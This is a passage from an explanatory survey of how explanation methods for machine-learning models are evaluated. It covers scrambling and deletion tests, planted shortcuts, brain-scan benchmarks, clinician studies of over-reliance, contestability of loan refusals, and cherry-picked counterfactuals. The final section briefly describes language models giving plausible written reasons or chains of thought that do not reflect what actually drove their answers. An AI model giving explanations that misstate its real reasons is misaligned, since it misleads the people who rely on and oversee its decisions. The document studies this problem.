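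These are good reasons not to rank methods by their scores on this test. They are less convincing as a defence of Guided Backpropagation, because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Keeping the plus and minus signs when comparing maps fixes one fault, and integrated gradients then passes. Results also vary with the task and the network. The test works best as a first check. An engineer shouldn't debug a network with a method that gives the same map for a trained network and a fully random one, but a method that passes could still produce noise.

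### Deleting the important features

If an explanation correctly identifies the features a model relies on, removing those features should change the output a lot. The deletion test removes features in order of importance and records the output after each step. An explanation scores better if the output falls faster.

The toy lender's successful applicant has a high income and savings, and scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Replacing income with 0 lowers the score to 1, while replacing savings with 0 lowers it to 2. Income matters more, so an explanation that ranks it first should do better on the test. But a tester might instead replace income with its most common value. If most of the lender's customers have a high income, that value is 1, and the applicant's score stays at 4.

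| Replacement values | Scores if income goes first | Scores if savings go first | Winning explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 0, savings 0 | 4, 1, 0 (average 1.67) | 4, 2, 0 (average 2.00) | Income ranked first |
| Income 1, savings 0 | 4, 4, 2 (average 3.33) | 4, 2, 2 (average 2.67) | Savings ranked first |

The model, the applicant and the two explanations are the same in both rows. Shapley values depend on a similar choice of reference point. If a lender calculates them with a reference of (0,0) and then tests them by replacing features with 0, it makes the same assumption twice, so a good result is weaker evidence than it seems.

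Real networks behave the same way. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a standard image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with random noise, a single value, a local average or shuffled pixels, among other options, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

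They also proved that this happens even when the model is a weighted sum. Suppose a lender's score is twice an applicant's income plus their savings, and the applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 3. Replacing savings with 0 lowers the score by 3 and replacing income with 0 lowers it by 2, so the best explanation under this test ranks savings first. Multiplying each gradient by the input gives this order. If the tester instead adds random noise of the same typical size to each feature, income affects the score twice as much as savings, and the plain gradient gives the best order. The tester can therefore determine which method scores best by choosing how to alter the features.

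An alternative is the insertion test, which starts with an image made up entirely of replacement values and adds the most important pixels back. Picard and colleagues tried it with 11 replacements and found the rankings much more stable, but this stability seems to come from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images quite unlike the photographs the network was trained on. An explanation can score well on such images by quickly making them look more normal, even if it hasn't identified the pixels behind the original prediction.

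Picard and colleagues describe a trade-off between replacements that remove a lot of information but produce unnatural images, and gentler ones that leave some of the information in place. They found no existing replacement that avoided both problems. With most of them, the network still made confident predictions from an image made up entirely of replacement values. They instead compute an image that produces zeros in the network's second-to-last layer, and use its pixels as replacements. This improves the trade-off, but every network needs its own image, which makes scores harder to compare between networks.

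Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose a different replacement. They make an adversarial copy of the input by changing each value slightly in the direction that most damages the prediction, then delete a feature by swapping in its value from this copy. They compared this with replacing features by zero and with filling them in from their neighbours, on images, sound recordings and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They made six comparisons, one for images and five for different types of sound and EEG data, grouped by whether the features were, for example, moments in time or frequencies.

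In all six, different explanation methods ranked as most faithful under the adversarial replacement and the zero replacement. In two of the six, a different method or variant ranked first under each of the three replacements.

Hsieh and colleagues checked the deletion tests using an explanation that ranks features at random. Deleting its "most important" features should do no more damage on average than deleting its "least important" ones, so any consistent difference comes from the test. This difference was generally smaller in the adversarial version than in the other two. The adversarial version also gave the most consistent rankings between deletion from the top of each list and deletion from the bottom in 30 of 48 combinations of data and network.

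But the adversarial replacement may have its own bias. In a weighted sum, it changes every feature by the same small amount, so the features with the largest gradients affect the output most and gradient methods should score best. On all five types of sound and EEG data, the adversarial test did rank a version of the gradient or of SmoothGrad first. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. The zero replacement ranked integrated gradients first on three of the five. These results are what we would expect from the proof by Picard and colleagues, and comparison with a random explanation can't reveal this kind of bias.

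Testers can also retrain the network on data with the features already removed, so that incomplete inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But they are then measuring how a new network behaves, when the customer wants to know about the original.

### Setting a problem with a known answer

Researchers would have less need for deletion tests if they knew which features a network used. They can come close to knowing by building the data themselves.

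The simplest approach is to use entirely artificial data. In their work on suppressor variables, Wilming and colleagues made images by adding a signal pattern that depended on the image's class, a distractor pattern of random strength, and noise, then trained linear classifiers on them. Since the distractor had nothing to do with the class, they counted only pixels in the signal pattern as correct. Most of the methods they tried, including LIME, SHAP and LRP, could not separate the signal from the distractor.

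Testers who use artificial data know what the images contain, but they still have to decide what counts as a correct explanation. The distractor is a suppressor variable, so highlighting it is a failure only if explanations are meant to identify features related to the outcome.

#### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in real images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to only one class of images, such as hands of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They also trained sound networks, in which the shortcuts almost never had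 this effect.

For the hand X-rays with the tag, they compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. By their rule of thumb, a structural similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, which relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
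| Sound network, which ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the tag in the first row, but they also pointed to it, only somewhat less strongly, when the network did not use it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound network. For the dog photographs, the gradient did even worse, scoring 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one.

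The result in the first row also depends on the engineer looking at X-rays with the tag. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without it, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps for these gave no clear warning. For three of the four methods, the maps from the faulty and sound networks differed, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer rarely has a sound version of the network to compare against. The blurred background was hard to detect even for a tester who knew about it. In an accompanying study with 200 people, no method led participants to clearly reject the faulty networks unless they had been warned about the shortcut.

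TCAV, a different type of explanation method, measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images. It found the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms on sound networks. But it missed the blur, and its results for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal any problem. Engineers can use TCAV to confirm a shortcut only if they already suspect it.

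This is consistent with the discovery of the watermark on the horse photographs, which was common enough that anyone who looked through plenty of heat maps would come across it. A tag on one X-ray in 10,000 would be much easier to miss. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces another way to measure whether a method can reveal unknown shortcuts and argues, less pessimistically, that some methods may be able to.

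Planted shortcuts can also make explanation methods look worse than they are. These tests give the highest score to a map that highlights only the tag, but a network that changes its answer when someone adds a tag may also be using the bones. A faithful map would then highlight both, and would score lower for including the bones.

#### Known answers in unaltered brain scans

Adding tags and stripes changes the images, and an explanation method might react to the alteration itself. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, 2025) avoided this by leaving the images unchanged and changing what the network had to predict. They used scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large medical research database.

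The researchers had the network predict how far the volume of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, differed from the volume expected from measurements of other regions. If a person's hippocampus measured 3.2 cm³ and the other measurements suggested 3.5 cm³, the network had to predict −0.3 cm³. Predicting the volume itself would have been a poor test because brain regions tend to shrink together with age. A network could then estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the fluid-filled ventricles, which are much easier to see, and an explanation that highlighted the ventricles might correctly show what the network had used.

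To confirm this worked, they erased the target region from the scans and trained new networks. For the hippocampus, the share of variation the network could predict fell from 72% to 4%. For most other regions, it fell to zero.

They then checked whether each method's map ranked the target region among the top three of roughly 100 brain regions, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance. They also counted false alarms, meaning maps with bright spots more than 2 cm from the target. The LRP figures below cover four versions of the method.

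| What the network predicts | Grad-CAM finds the region | SmoothGrad finds the region | LRP false alarms | SmoothGrad false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |
| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
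| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |

Brain-imaging researchers use Grad-CAM and LRP more than any other explanation methods, according to two literature surveys that Siegel and colleagues consulted. Grad-CAM had passed the scrambling test, so passing it doesn't mean that a method will find the right region. The results were similar with a second type of network.

The choice of explanation method can change a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's age from their scans and applied it to 142 patients with multiple sclerosis, who often have enlarged ventricles. LRP and Grad-CAM suggested that the network was treating the large ventricles as a sign of age. SmoothGrad suggested that the network had learned to discount them, so a researcher who used only one of these methods would not have seen the disagreement.

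The known answers are less certain than they appear, because predicting −0.3 requires estimating both the actual size of the hippocampus and the size that the rest of the brain would suggest. Using other regions may therefore be legitimate. Erasing the hippocampus shows that the network depends on it, but doesn't rule out that the network also uses other regions. Likewise, the bank's model in the last section depended on the balance but also used the payment.

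Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that medical users want to see the regions directly related to the prediction. Some of LRP's false alarms could still be faithful to the model. SmoothGrad's results are some evidence against this, because gradients usually pick up suppressor variables, yet SmoothGrad found little outside the target regions. Grad-CAM missed the target itself, which suppressor variables would not explain.

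The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs, where Grad-CAM and LRP scored well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues conclude that methods developed for photographs may not suit brain scans, which have fewer sharp edges and distinct objects. That is plausible, but the two tests defined the correct region differently. For the photographs, it was the outline of the main object, and nobody had established that the network used only the object. If a network recognized a horse photograph by its watermark, a map that accurately highlighted the watermark would be scored as wrong. The brain-scan results are therefore more trustworthy than the photograph results, and a hospital shouldn't assume that a method tested on photographs will work on its scans.

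### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Many medical studies judge a heat map by whether it highlights what a doctor would. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) made this comparison unusually carefully in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. On a set of chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten types of finding, including collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts and medical devices. A separate group of radiologists independently outlined the same findings, to show how closely experts agree. The researchers then compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with the first set of outlines.

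The study used two measures to compare heat maps with radiologists' outlines. The first, overlap, is the area that both mark divided by the total area that either marks. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels and a heat map marks 300, with 80 in common, the overlap is 80/320 = 0.25. The second, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the map's brightest point falls inside the radiologist's outline.

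Grad-CAM generally did best, but it was clearly worse than the second group of radiologists. Its overlap was 26.6% lower on average (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. Low resolution is one likely cause of its difficulties. Grad-CAM calculated a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square about 140 pixels across.

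A poor result could also come from the network. Saporta and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- The network uses the wrong part of the image, and the map correctly shows this.
- The network uses the right part, and the map is wrong.
- Both the network and the map are wrong.

An explanation map may overlap little with the area radiologists marked because it misrepresents what the network used, or because it accurately shows that the network used a different area. The overlap score can be the same in both cases. For example, the network recognised medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' markings was only 0.163. The map may have been poor, or the network may have needed only a short piece of a tube to recognise it, while the radiologists marked its whole length. In the second case, a faithful map should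 have a low overlap.

Good agreement with experts is just as ambiguous. Hearts are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a method that always highlighted the middle of the chest would do quite well on enlarged hearts without using the network. Expert comparison therefore measures plausibility and the network's quality together, and faithfulness affects the score only indirectly. The comparison is still useful to a hospital that wants software to show doctors where a finding is, because it tests that ability, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the software reached its diagnosis for a good reason. Saporta and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge whether a network is using the right part of the image.

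### How far the tests agree

No method did well on every test. The table compares four of them, using the results of the studies in this section.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Deletion | Known answers | Radiologists' markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Passed | Gradient lost to Guided Backpropagation and LRP | SmoothGrad did best on brain scans | Not tested |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed | Beat the gradient | Best at finding the planted tag, but with the most false alarms | Not tested |
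| Grad-CAM | Passed | Best on images with two of three replacements | Often missed the right brain region | Generally the best of seven methods, but worse than radiologists |
| LRP | Did poorly | Beat the gradient | Many false alarms on brain scans | Generally behind Grad-CAM |

The deletion results in the first, second and fourth rows come from Binder and colleagues, who were surprised that scrambling and deletion ranked the methods so differently. Some disagreement is reasonable because the tests measure different things. A method could depend strongly on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong features. But the disagreement also lets anyone who wants to show that a particular method works choose favorable tests. For example, the maker of a medical device that uses Grad-CAM could truthfully report that the method passed a well-known test and came first in a comparison with radiologists.

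Researchers can choose from many more than four tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations without human participants, and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Some groups measure faithfulness, while others measure whether an explanation is short, whether similar inputs get similar explanations, or how quickly the software runs. A false explanation can score well on all of these other measures. The paper also compared 30 earlier reviews and found no agreed standard. Many studies still show only a few convincing examples, which makes it easy to leave out the bad ones.

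The metrics used to score explanations also need testing. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tests seven metrics on eight explanation methods, using brain scans from UK Biobank and from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. It checks whether explanations with good scores agree with three kinds of medical evidence: point-by-point statistical comparisons of brain tissue, known links with the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments.

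Scores on many widely used metrics had almost no relationship to the quality of the explanation. Scores also often depended more on the type of network than on explanation quality, so a developer could improve them by changing the network and keeping the same explanation method. Only one metric, Robustness, did well throughout. It measures whether explanations stay the same when engineers retrain the network from a different random starting point.

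This result is useful because a company can measure stability without knowing the correct explanation. But stability isn't enough. An edge detector draws the same outlines however many times engineers retrain the network, so it would get a perfect Robustness score. The scrambling test would reveal this flaw, which is a good reason to use both tests. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because a retrained network may rely on a different brain region when two regions carry nearly the same information.

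The medical evidence is also a questionable standard for faithfulness, because it shows which parts of the brain are related to age or disease, and a network may be using something else. If a network had learned to recognise the scanner, as the pneumonia detectors could recognise the hospital, a faithful map would disagree with the medical evidence. A metric chosen because it agrees with that evidence would then give a higher score to a map of the brain regions a doctor expects to see, and the engineer would be less likely to discover the fault.

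## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

None of the tests in the last section involves anyone making a decision. A doctor can look at a faithful heat map and still miss what it reveals about the model, and a borrower who is refused a loan can receive a true counterfactual and still have no way to dispute the refusal. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to some people and not to others, and compare the results.

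### Following the model when it is wrong

Doctors and loan officers who work with a model need to know when to trust it. The main danger is over-reliance, which researchers measure as the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept.

For a yes-or-no decision, a short formula shows how over-reliance affects accuracy. Suppose a model is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people accept a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one, so people's accuracy is

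$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

Suppose an explanation makes every answer more convincing but gives no clue about the model's errors. To use invented figures, it might raise the share of right answers that doctors accept from 95% to 97%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 48%. The overall effect on their decisions then depends heavily on how often the model is right.

| Model's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
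|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 60% | 81.0% | 79.0% |

A hospital that tested these explanations with an excellent model would conclude that they help. If the model later got worse, perhaps because a shortcut it relied on stopped working, the same explanations would do harm.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in much of the earlier research, people helped by a model and its explanations were less accurate than the model alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with this help. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

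Bansal and colleagues therefore used models that were about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online either to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually words highlighted by LIME.

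On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words supporting that answer. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer and book reviews, phrases highlighted by a person did not help significantly more than those highlighted by LIME, so LIME's faults are unlikely to be the only reason explanations didn't help.

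For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects were not visible in the averages. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could easily spot the model's mistakes and learned to ignore the model.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors catch a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure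 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

The clinicians judged two cases without a model and six with one. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biases, in which the model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps contained a clue to this, because they highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bones with the low density typical of old age.

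Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how it changed with each kind of help.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

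The heat maps reduced the loss from the biased model by only about 2.3 points. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have reduced the loss somewhat, had no effect or slightly increased it. Even with a 7.2-point reduction, the clinicians would have done better with no model.

The heat maps probably failed because they were hard to interpret. A clinician had to know that bright areas are the ones the model relied on, recognise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. An explanation in words, such as "this estimate is high mainly because the patient is over 80", might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

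The participants were also judging written cases, with no patient in front of them and little time to get used to the model. The results therefore don't rule out that other explanations or better training could protect clinicians from a biased model, but they do show that a hospital shouldn't count on heat maps for that protection.

Studies with ordinary, unbiased models have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations brought no significant further gain. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%, a statistically significant difference. But the effect again varied considerably between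 individuals, as 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. SmoothGrad did best at finding the right region in the brain-scan tests described earlier. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a technically good explanation method may still improve doctors' accuracy little beyond what the prediction alone achieves.

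### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

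The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A small maze is easy to solve without help, but in a large one, following a highlighted line is much less work than finding the way out.

Their other experiments support this account. When participants got the route as written directions, which are tedious to follow, they relied on wrong suggestions as much as people who got no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people tried this version. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

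Loan decisions and diagnoses are harder to verify than maze solutions. A route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit another way, so the explanation doesn't have to be faithful. A lender can't give its loan officers comparable proof, because no list of reasons can prove that an applicant would default. The maze results are more relevant to software that points out something a person can inspect, such as a possible fracture on an X-ray.

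### How rarely researchers test this

Most research on explanation methods does not test the explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh and colleagues, 2025) gives its main finding in its title. It is cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI when more is at stake.

The studies that do involve people vary in quality. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey of 97 clinicians, respondents rated Grad-CAM as highly understandable and trustworthy. A survey can't show whether its heat maps improved the clinicians' diagnoses, and Grad-CAM often missed the right region in the brain-scan tests.

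People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. On the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of participants who saw highlighted phrases chosen by a person found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

The choice of cases can also make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so $a$ in the formula above was 1, and anything that persuaded people to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have the opposite effect. To show that its explanations are safe, a company has to include cases where the model is wrong and report them separately.

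### Getting a different decision or showing that this one was wrong

A doctor can overrule a model, but a borrower who is refused a loan usually can't. A borrower who accepts that the lender was right can ask what to change about their circumstances and then apply again, which researchers call recourse. The borrower can instead contest the decision, but needs evidence of a mistake. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions.

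Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods provide very little of this evidence. They judge a lender's decision by the lender's own standard, which might be to approve everyone who has at least a 70% chance of repaying, given their data. The lender doesn't know the true chance, so it uses a model's estimate. It has made a mistake if the estimate puts an applicant on the wrong side of the 70% threshold.

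Comparing an explanation with common sense may reveal a mistake without proving that an applicant was wrongly refused. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved someone almost identical who earned €100 more. If such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval, in which case the refusal was right.

LIME gives even weaker evidence. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's score, which seems absurd. If it is absurd, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, then the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applications. But they could still be right for this one, or wrong by too little to change the decision.

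Anchors, which are if-then rules, can conflict with people's ideas about what counts as a good reason. For example, the rule might be that the lender refuses nearly everyone who has changed jobs recently, while the applicant thinks a high salary should be enough for approval. The lender can reply that it isn't enough for someone with an unstable job history, and the anchor doesn't settle the argument.

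Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, each of these conflicts means the model is wrong for some input close to the applicant's. Since nearly every model makes some errors, such a conflict gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the data. A lender may have an old salary on file, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. Applicants should therefore be able to see the data the lender used and have the model rerun with corrected values. If the corrected data lead to an approval, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model.

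Applicants could also ask whether equally good models would have made the same decision. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve. If approval is right, 70 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, if $q$ is the share of models that approve, the chance is at least

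$$\min(q,\,1-q).$$

This figure is the chance of picking a wrong model before anyone knows what that model decided. An applicant who has already been refused can't conclude that there is a 30% chance the refusal was wrong, because if refusal is the right decision, all 70 refusing models are right. But since the models disagree, the applicant can still fairly complain that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

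Finally, applicants could present relevant facts that the model didn't use. If detection software flags a student's essay as cheating, for instance, the student could show dated drafts. This may be the most persuasive evidence, but the software has no input for it, so a person has to decide how much it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that hearing such evidence could be costly. Training many models would also be expensive, and letting applicants query a model could reveal trade secrets.

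### How far counterfactuals support a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They ask whether an explanation gives someone enough evidence to demand a review, even if it doesn't prove the decision was wrong. An error among similar cases might be enough, though it wouldn't satisfy Freiesleben and colleagues.

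Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination, a use that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If an employer's model rejects someone who would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that person has strong grounds for a complaint. But a counterfactual written for recourse would leave out race, because it should include only changes that people can make. An applicant who wants both to challenge the rejection and to learn what they could change needs at least two explanations.

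The employer would also have to check combinations. A model might reject a Black woman, and also reject an otherwise identical white woman or Black man, but select an otherwise identical white man for interview. If there are five characteristics that the employer must not use, it would have to check 31 combinations of changes, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. These checks may also miss discrimination. If the model never receives ethnicity but infers it from postcodes, changing the applicant's ethnicity alone will not affect the output.

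A counterfactual is often only part of what someone needs to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him after personality tests. A counterfactual could confirm that he would have got an interview with better test results. He would also need to show that his condition caused the poor results and that it didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from previous jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

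Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to reveal errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is already lower, she will notice the mistake. If it tells her about a different change that would also have led to approval, she won't. The bank could avoid this problem by showing her the record.

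Huang and Grote propose letting people ask their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different ethnicity, without relying on the employer to choose. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or learn private information from it. Many people wouldn't know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help them.

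This proposal addresses the main weakness of a single counterfactual, which is that the person who needs it doesn't choose it. But it would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. A lender could start with the cheaper parts by showing every refused applicant their data and answering a few questions about changes to it.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

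A company that has to explain a refusal usually chooses the explanation method and its settings, and it may not want to help the applicant prove a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues, citing Bordt and colleagues (2022), note that the two sides' interests conflict in many real settings. In the toy lender example, the choice of reference point for Shapley values determined whether a refused applicant got any reason.

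Counterfactuals leave similar freedom to choose an explanation, because many different changes can reverse the same decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob refuses. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but he leaves out that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Two years later, Alice has a raise, applies again and gets the loan, without learning that she could have contested the refusal.

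Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available under the company's own ranking rule. If Bob's rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest changes, he has broken it, because his explanation involved two changes and changing Alice's gender is only one. But a company can also choose the rule after seeing the possible explanations. There are several reasonable ways to define the smallest change, and one of them may favour the explanation the company prefers.

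They tested whether an auditor could catch this, using a public dataset of personal records and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. They imagined a company that claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the company's code would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but checking 100 would have exposed eight in which a better explanation existed.

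General measures of quality were even less useful for detecting the bias. The researchers ran the program from many random starting points, with and without the secret restriction, and compared the runs in pairs. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted version produced explanations with fewer changes on average. An auditor who looked only at how short or realistic the explanations were could easily have preferred those from the restricted version.

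What an outside checker can establish depends mainly on access:

- With only the explanations, the checker can rarely prove anything. An exception is when the explanations contradict the company's description of its model, for example by implying a pattern too complicated for the simple formula it claims to use.
- With part of the procedure, the checker can test some of the company's claims but often can't tell deliberate selection from chance.
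- With the model, data, code, settings, random starting points and ranking rule, the checker can repeat the procedure and see whether it gives the same explanations. The company could still have tried other procedures first and kept quiet about the results.

Hinns and colleagues therefore expect limiting the company's choices beforehand to work better than catching bad ones afterwards. Regulators could set a standard procedure for each sector, including the ranking rule and the random starting points. A bank would then have much less room to look for a convenient explanation, but the procedure could still leave out the counterfactual a particular applicant needs.

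An auditor who mainly wants to know whether the model uses gender would do better to test the model directly than to start from the company's explanations. With access to the model, the auditor can change the recorded gender in thousands of applications and count how many decisions change. This test doesn't require an explanation method, and the company can't influence the result by choosing a ranking rule. To find out whether other features serve as proxies for gender, the auditor would also have to compare how the model treats men and women who are equally likely to repay.

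## Explanations of large language models

An image classifier or a credit model produces only a label or a score, so explaining its output requires a separate method. A large language model, which generates text one word or word fragment at a time, can also write an explanation of its own output. If a bank asks one why it recommended refusing a loan, it will reply in clear, fluent sentences.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a question before the answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. A model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. On this basis, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful if the prompt can affect the answer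 without going through it.

Suppose a language model writes that an applicant's income is too low for the repayments, and then recommends refusal. If the postcode led to that recommendation, and the model would also have recommended refusing a richer applicant from the same street, the text about income had no part in the decision.

Readers cannot tell from the wording of a language model's explanation whether it describes what the model actually relied on. Language models learn from human writing, including people's explanations of their own decisions, so they tend to give reasons that a person would find sensible. The heat map that highlighted snow in the wolf photographs at least looked odd, but a language model that relied on the snow could easily write a paragraph about the shape of the ears instead.

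### Planting a hint

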